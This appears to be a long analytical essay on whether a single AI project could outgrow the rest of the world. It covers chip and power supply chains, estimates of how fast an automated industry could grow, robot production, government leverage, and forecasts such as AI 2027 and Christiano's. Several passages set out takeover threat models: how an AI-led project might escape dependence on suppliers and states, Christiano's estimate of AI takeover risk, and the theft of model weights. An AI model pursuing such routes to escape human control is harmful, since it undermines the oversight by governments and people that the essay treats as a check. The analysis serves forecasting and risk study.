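An AI chip passes through several companies, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the main steps. Designers such as Nvidia and Google send their plans to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all the world's AI chips. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three other companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies the processor with data. TSMC then packages the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

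| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Latest known shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | A year or two per generation | None, but designers compete for the same factories |
| EUV machines | ASML | About 70 machines a year now, perhaps 100 by 2030 | Possible limit from 2028 to 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | One to two years for a plant already planned | Demand well above supply in October 2026 |
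| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | At least two years to end the present shortage | Sold out, probably through 2027 |
| Packaging | TSMC | About a year to ease the last shortage | Late 2024 to early 2025 |

The ASML figures are the least reliable in the table. They come from *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. The notes also give an estimate of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt of AI chips. At that rate, the roughly 700 machines expected by 2030 could support at most 200 gigawatts. AI data centres had tens of gigawatts in late 2025.

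TSMC is expanding faster than it ever has. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to Zhang (2026) in *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October earnings call. A second plant in Arizona should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. But the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, couldn't say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

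The worst shortage in AI chip production has moved from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that packaging limited production until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and by then memory had become scarce. Memory now makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

These shortages affect how a leader can get more chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor capacity. A company willing to pay enough could therefore take processor capacity from phone makers, but it would have to take most of the memory from other AI companies. In the short run, a leader can increase its share of the world's compute more easily than it can increase the total. That helps it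 with the research test, because each chip it gains this way leaves a rival with one fewer.

The total is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power, increasing 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. So the number of AI researchers the world's chips could run is growing faster than chip sales suggest, for followers as well as for the leader.

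### Buildings and electricity

Finished chips are useless without networking equipment, a building, cooling and power. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* warns that companies building their own computing clusters may face delays in networking, power and cooling. Networking equipment and buildings have more suppliers than EUV machines, so a project that can't get them from one company can usually try another.

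The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle and Colossus 2 could easily be in the wrong order.

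Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Present plans wouldn't keep up that pace. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, a little more than twice New Carlisle's present power. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, as they have recently, the record for computing capacity would double about every ten months. Companies may still announce larger sites, but they would have to build them quickly to maintain the seven-month pace.

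Electrical equipment takes longer to get than a building takes to put up. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by the end of 2025 they were taking orders for delivery near the end of the decade. Connecting a large site to the grid can also take years, because the utility may have to build new lines and power stations first.

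### Running chips, adding chips and replacing the chain

How much a project depends on outsiders varies with what it is trying to do. To keep running the chips it already has, it needs electricity, cooling, a building and permission from whoever owns them. To add more chips, it also needs TSMC, ASML and all the other manufacturers in the chip supply chain. To replace that whole chain, it would have to make everything itself, including the equipment used to build chipmaking machines.

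Running existing chips is cheap compared with buying them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis site cost $35.8 billion. Electricity to run it at full capacity for a year would cost about $810 million, or 2% of that, assuming a price of 7 cents a kilowatt-hour and that cooling and other overheads add 40% to the power its computers use.

A software intelligence explosion could therefore begin without any new chips if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The supply chain would matter little at first. Suppose a project's software becomes twice as efficient every month while its stock of chips grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently did. In six months, the software becomes 64 times as efficient, while the number of chips only doubles. If every chip supplier stopped deliveries at the start, the project would lose one of these seven doublings.

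The loss would be much greater if useful experiments have to grow along with the models, but researchers haven't settled whether they do. A project may not even control the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chips at Colossus 2 but shares them with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Epoch AI reported that in early 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of the older Colossus 1 site, and would pay up to $15 billion a year for its share of the two sites. If Anthropic started to pull away from everyone else, SpaceXAI, as a competitor, would have a strong reason to end the lease. Google is less exposed to this risk because it owns its chips.

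Adding chips is slower. A plant that TSMC decides to build today won't produce anything until about 2028, and the leading developers can't keep taking a larger share of existing production forever. Epoch AI calculates that once their share stops growing, fourfold yearly growth in compute would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double each year. If that spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

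Replacing all or most of the supply chain matters for the economic claim because suppliers grow along with a customer that depends on them. If a project pays outside suppliers a share *c* of its revenue, each dollar of sales adds 1 − *c* dollars to world output from the project and *c* dollars from its suppliers. The project's share of world output therefore can't exceed 1 − *c*, however large it grows. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute alone in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it could never produce more than 45% of world output, though national accountants would raise that limit somewhat by counting research as investment.

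A project could raise this limit by buying its suppliers instead of replacing them, but their owners would have to sell and several governments would have to agree. If the project expected outsiders to try to stop it, it would also have to replace or control almost every essential input, because one missing part can stop a factory.

China's attempt to make its own AI chips is the best test so far of how hard it is to do without the existing supply chain. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls cut it off from TSMC. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Venkat Somala (2026) estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Its data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggled chips may make up a third of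 China's total compute, which suggests that buying from the existing chain is much easier than copying it.

Unlike Huawei, an American project could buy EUV machines while it learned to build its own. It might also have AI engineers far better than any human ones. But the supply chain is longer than the table shows. ASML, for example, gets the mirrors for its EUV machines from a single German company, Zeiss, which has its own suppliers.

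### Attempts to depend on fewer suppliers

Several companies have brought part of the supply chain in-house. Google designs its own TPU chips and Amazon its own Trainium chips, so neither relies entirely on Nvidia. Both still need TSMC and the three memory makers. Google also depends on the chip company Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

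Tesla and SpaceX have gone further by starting Terafab, a project to manufacture chips. TSMC is negotiating with them over how it might use the capacity. Wei has said that the two sides could work together in various ways, but that TSMC would have to run the factory. Musk's companies could therefore end up with a chip factory that they can't operate without TSMC. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that people in the industry saw Wei's comments as a sign that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. TSMC had just reported a gross margin of 66%, meaning it kept about two thirds of its revenue after the direct cost of making the chips.

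Private power plants remove the wait for a grid connection. To get Colossus 2 running quickly, xAI (now SpaceXAI) put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The site still needs turbines, spare parts and gas from other companies, and Mississippi can withdraw its permission.

Money can also buy priority. Some of SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for new memory production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. They would get memory sooner but wouldn't learn how to make it. Similarly, American subsidies for TSMC's Arizona plants make the United States less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but its AI companies remain just as dependent on TSMC.

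### How fast an automated industry could double

If AI could do all human mental work and control robots that did the physical work, factories could build more factories without waiting for people. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. It finds that the economy's physical output would double about once a year if it used 2017 production methods and reinvested almost everything it produced.

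The calculation is easier to follow for an economy with only one product. Let *K* be the number of years of output tied up in machines and buildings, and *s* the share of output that the economy reinvests after replacing what wears out. Its growth rate is

*g* = *s*/*K*.

If *K* is 1.2 years, an economy that reinvests all its output doubles in 10 months, and one that reinvests half doubles in 20 months, which matches Binder's full calculation. Today's economy reinvests very little beyond replacing old equipment, because new factories would have nobody to work in them.

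Binder assumes no new technology after AI reaches human level, which makes the estimate cautious in one respect. Even a tenfold increase in the price of robots hardly changes the growth rate. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

Growth would start much more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to build them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time. Binder also expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in two.

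In Davidson's calculation, a single company had to double its capital every month to win within nine months. By the formula above, *K* would have to fall to about six weeks. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in that time if it worked around the clock and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour. But power stations and chip factories would also have to double every month, and they take years to pay for themselves.

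Binder's result also applies to an economy that contains all 402 industries. A company that owned only a few would have to buy from the rest, so it could not outgrow them by much for long. Binder points out that a two-year head start would give a country four times the production. If a company began with 0.1% of world output, the same head start would raise its share to only about 0.4%.

Power plants and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, not counting permits, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). If automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them are doing so at any time, their number doubles every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think later growth could be much faster, with output doubling every few months, because robots would work around the clock and get cheaper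 as companies made more of them. Unlike a software explosion on a fixed set of chips, an industrial explosion could also produce more hardware until it ran short of natural resources.

If history is a guide at all, growth could be even faster. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson divides the human past into three periods of steady growth, with doubling times of about 250,000 years for foraging, 1,000 years for farming and 15 years for industry. If the next period speeds up by as much as one of the last two did, output will double every three weeks to three months. This estimate extrapolates from only two transitions, both of which changed how fast humanity as a whole grew.

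The shortest estimates of doubling time come from biology. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 podcast interview that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, since grass does so using little more than sunlight and water. He called this an upper limit on speed that robots would approach only after many improvements. Grass also makes all its own parts from soil and air, which no factory can do. Davidson and MacAskill place machines with this ability late in their account of industrial growth, which begins with people following instructions from AI, moves to robots that can build more robots, and ends with manufacturing at atomic precision.

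### Robots today

Robot production is tiny compared with what any of these estimates requires. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing, so Denain and Rivière don't expect the trend to be reliable. The world also made 570,000 robotic arms, but that number was doubling only every eight years.

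Denain and Rivière ask how fast robot production could grow if robots could suddenly do most manual work and humans still ran the factories. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries, though an existing car plant can be converted in under a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough to build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

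Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. The upper figure would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. If each robot did the work of five people by working almost all the time, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, 10 million robots would equal 50 million workers, or less than 2% of the world's workforce. AI could speed up production by finding better designs and directing construction, but Denain and Rivière left that out. In the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, sudden demand typically multiplied the yearly growth factor for weapons and materials by 1.4 to 2.2, with governments directing much of the effort.

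AI models can already control robots, though not well enough to run a factory alone. Binder lists folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes among the tasks they can do. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, which still leaves enough failures that somebody needs to be nearby. General-purpose language models do worse. Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid the same month, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

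### Permission from governments

Governments can stop a project at any point in the chain. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including the newly released Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October article on the legal website Lawfare described the government's powers over new models as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order of the same month had called for a voluntary one.

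The order cost Anthropic almost three weeks of sales of its best models. The power to block sales would be less useful against a local takeoff, because a project that was hoarding its AI wouldn't be trying to sell it. To stop such a project, a government would first have to know what it was doing, and then forbid it to use its models internally or cut off its electricity or chips.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even when the chips never enter China. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely. A government that holds back a follower may help the leader pull away, so its power over chips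 doesn't always make a local takeoff less likely.

An American project needs chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Any of these countries could restrict sales if it thought the project was about to outgrow the rest of the world, though it would probably face strong American pressure not to.

Local opposition mainly affects new data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states considered 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A developer that loses a vote can look for another town, though this takes time, and existing sites are mostly unaffected. Local votes are therefore much better for slowing the growth of compute than for stopping a software explosion already under way.

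Binder argues that regulation couldn't prevent an industrial explosion for long, because states and countries that allowed it would become much richer than those that didn't. This may be true of the technology as a whole, but it applies less to a particular company. If the United States shut down one project, the chips and factories would stay in the United States, and another country's growth wouldn't help the project's owners. A government might also back a project or take it over, and then its power to stop the project wouldn't protect anyone else.

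### A modern power sent back to 1910

Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910, but German tanks might have run out of petrol even if they had beaten every army they met. Germany in 1939 depended on imports and had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish the conquest of Western Europe. Until 1941 it bought much of what it needed from the Soviet Union. The Russia of 1910 couldn't have supplied the same goods, and the rest of Europe couldn't have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality.

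Kokotajlo accepted that the German economy would collapse, but thought Germany would conquer Western Europe first and use the industry there. If not, he thought it could spend a year or two adapting its economy to 1910 and conquer the world afterwards.

His first answer doesn't apply well to AI. Germany would have captured the industry of 1910, which couldn't make what a 1939 army needed. Similarly, a project that seized an ordinary chip plant couldn't make advanced AI chips there without new machines and people who knew how to use them.

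The second answer is stronger because an AI project, unlike Germany in this story, still has trading partners and can buy what it needs from them until it no longer needs to. Kokotajlo described how this might work in the interview with Rodriguez. A company with superintelligent AI would buy car factories or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make robots. It would pay millions of people to build and staff more factories, with AI coaching unskilled workers through each task by phone. Robots would gradually take over their work.

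Chips could last through part of this transition. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips were typically used to train frontier models until about 3.9 years after release, and companies usually replaced them because better chips had arrived, not because they had stopped working. A project that owned its chips could keep its AI running for several years after a break with its suppliers. In that time it would have to recreate the whole supply chain. TSMC takes one to two years to finish a single plant, even with every supplier helping.

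So the plan works best if outsiders keep selling to the project until it no longer needs them. Most suppliers would be reluctant to stop, because a competitor would take the business. But TSMC and ASML have almost no competitors in their most advanced products, so either could refuse to sell without losing the project's business to a competitor.

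## Forecasts and scenarios

Forecasters usually try to predict when AI will take over AI research. Only a few have estimated how far ahead the first company would be at that point, and the best-known estimates come from a work of fiction.

### The leads in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how superintelligence might arrive. The leading company is OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are at first three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the best Chinese company, trails by about six months because it is short of compute. China then puts its new chips into a single site with about 10% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as one top American laboratory has.

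Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027, which helps DeepCent narrow OpenBrain's lead from six months in 2026 to two months by October. The gap in capability still grows, because AI systems now do OpenBrain's research and its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI. At that speed, a two-month lead is worth more than eight years of research without AI. The six-month lead in 2026, when AI made OpenBrain's progress only 50% faster, was worth nine months.

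The scenario gives enough detail to apply the research test. OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's AI compute, so it must be four times as productive as everyone else to match their combined research. AI multiplies its research speed by about 4 in March 2027 and by 50 in September. If that multiplier grows at a steady rate, a competitor six months behind is working at less than a twelfth of OpenBrain's speed in September, and one three months behind at a little under a third. OpenBrain therefore passes the test easily if everyone else trails by six months, but just fails it if they trail by three. It needs a lead of about 3.3 months, which is near the bottom of the scenario's range for how far competitors trail.

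OpenBrain also gets help from the US government, which in one of the scenario's two endings makes the trailing American companies sell it most of their compute. This raises its share from 20% to 50%, at which point it needs no productivity advantage. In the other ending, the American and Chinese superintelligences make a deal and design a joint successor. So even with a fiftyfold speed-up, neither ending has one project simply outgrowing its closest rival.

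Writing a scenario in this much detail helps test whether its parts fit together, but it is not evidence that the gap will be six months or that exactly one theft will succeed. *AI 2027* could have included a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, which would have left the two sides nearly level. It is set in 2027 because its writers considered that the single most likely year, though their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger and co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. He also thought that power would by default end up with a small group, which could include more than one company.

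The scenario's gaps have been fairly accurate for China, whose models have trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, but they look too long for the leading American companies. In 2026, OpenAI twice closed Anthropic's lead on the Artificial Analysis index within about a month, so a gap of more than three months between those two would now be unusual.

### The November 2026 update

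For most of 2026, the scenario's pace looked too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the things they could measure were progressing at about 65% of the predicted rate. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

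METR's report on Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from it that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the company five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

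All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

These headline forecasts estimate when the first company will reach the milestone, and they don't revise the assumed gap between companies. The most important evidence for the dates comes from Anthropic alone. If Anthropic's rivals have also sped up, the dates could be right even if the gap hasn't changed.

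Today's speed-up is also much too small for a project with a short lead to outgrow the rest of the world's research. At 1.7 times the normal pace, a three-month lead equals about five months of ordinary research. A project with a tenth of the world's research inputs needs a ninefold advantage in software efficiency to match the rest. If efficiency would double every year without AI's help, that advantage equals 38 months of ordinary progress, and the speed-up would have to reach almost 13 for a three-month lead to provide it.

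Theft could shorten the lead further. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. A thief who gets only the recipe still needs the chips and time for a training run. At a speed-up of 13, the leader would make more than three years of progress at the old pace while the thief spent three months on training.

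### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Jane Street, the trading firm that hosted the 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, arranged a new panel on the same question in San Francisco in October 2026. A sponsor's notice published with Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) lists the speakers as Kokotajlo, Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. There seems to be no public record of what they said, but Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, talked at length on Patel's podcast the following month.

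In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They didn't consider this a huge difference, and agreed that civilisation needs a workable plan in either case. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

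Erdil used "explosion" to mean that AI improves itself on a fixed stock of chips and makes something like ten years of progress in six months. Everyone would progress at 20 times the old speed, so a three-month lead would be equal to five years of progress at the old speed. If software used to become twice as good every year, the leader's would be 32 times as good as a follower's, which would more than make up for having only a tenth of the world's research inputs. Without the explosion, the same lead would make the leader's software only 1.2 times as good. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore supports the research claim much more than Erdil's does, even if both expect the same gap between companies.

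Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% are probabilities of an explosion, and a local takeoff also requires the explosion to stay inside one project. If half of explosions did, the probability of a local takeoff would be 10% using Erdil's figure and 25% using Kokotajlo's. If one in ten did, it would be 2% and 5%. Two people who agreed on the probability of an explosion could still disagree about a local takeoff more than these two do, because one might expect the leader to be alone while the other expected three companies to reach that point in the same month.

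Erdil's slower path is also worse for a single project because, if progress continues to depend on more chips, the leader has to keep paying for them, probably by selling AI to everyone else. This is consistent with the argument for selling AI that Erdil and Barnett made in 2025.

The two also agreed that America should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. That advice makes most sense if China will still be able to build such systems itself, because a project that had already outgrown the rest of the world would have little need for China to sign one.

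### Christiano on stolen superintelligence

Christiano gave a more alarming forecast in a November 2026 interview with Patel. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises the forecast as a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless development slows. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

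This differs greatly, at least in speed, from the gradual takeoff that Christiano described in 2018. That takeoff would begin with world output doubling over four years, or growing about 19% a year, and output is now growing far more slowly. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and quickly made the economy double every year, there would be no four-year doubling first. There could still be one if superintelligent AI needed several years to build enough robots and factories.

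Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's view on the number of projects has also changed less than the forecast suggests. In 2018 Christiano expected that slightly weaker AI would already be in wide use when the best system arrived. Now Christiano worries that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, somebody would probably steal or leak it or the techniques for making it. China could then get superintelligence in the middle of the explosion, which would make it much harder for the American companies to slow down.

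In both accounts the leader fails to keep its advantage to itself, because customers and competitors spread the technology in the first and thieves do in the second. Theft would probably spread it to far fewer people, since only a government or a very large company would have the chips to make good use of a stolen superintelligence. Theft might therefore lead to two or three dangerous projects instead of one.

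Kokotajlo expects spying to get harder once AI does the research, and he could also be right if security improves during the explosion. The outcome would then depend on whether a thief got in early and whether the stolen system was good enough to keep up afterwards.

Christiano wants the laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. This would reduce the danger from theft, but it could make a local takeoff more likely, because a company that can keep its secrets from Chinese spies can probably keep them from its American competitors too. But if the leader paused alone, its followers would use the time to catch up.

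Alexander has defended a different plan, which relies entirely on a lead in time. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes this "plan C", the more responsible companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use that lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful competitors caught up. The essay objects that this is much the same as openly racing for dominance, since both assume the good side should get there first.

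Plan C is also difficult in practice because it needs months, while racing mainly increases a company's lead in capability. With the gaps that leading American companies have had recently, plan C might provide a few weeks.

### Questions that surveys leave out

None of the main surveys of AI researchers seems to ask how far apart the leading developers will be. The closest question, in a 2023 survey led by Grace with 2,778 respondents in all, presented an argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. A little over half of those who answered gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, but they could have been imagining one company or many.

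In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a small group of AI experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI progress was to become about three times as fast, and what this would do to society. This came closer to the subject, but it also concerned the pace of the field as a whole. Prediction markets let people bet on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month, but the payout doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

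It would be more useful to forecast how many months will pass between the first company having a superhuman AI researcher and the second having one. Forecasters could also estimate what share of the world's AI research the first company will be doing by then.

### How independent the forecasts are

Several well-informed people shortened their forecasts in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, observes that many of them were reacting to the same METR report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions separately. Mowshowitz also asks why they needed the report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting.

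The forecasters also borrow each other's models. Lifland and colleagues used six main methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Two are versions of their own earlier model, and another is a simple model by Davidson. Gan's copying rate comes from an AI Futures Project scenario. If that scenario's six-month gap is wrong, the copying rate is wrong too, so agreement between the two doesn't confirm either.

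This borrowing is hard to avoid, because outsiders have so little data. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing the figures that would help to settle whether a software explosion is possible. Most of these figures are held only by AI companies. Even publishing them might not be enough to measure the gap between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each know how good their own unreleased models are but can't see the other's, so neither can be sure which is ahead.
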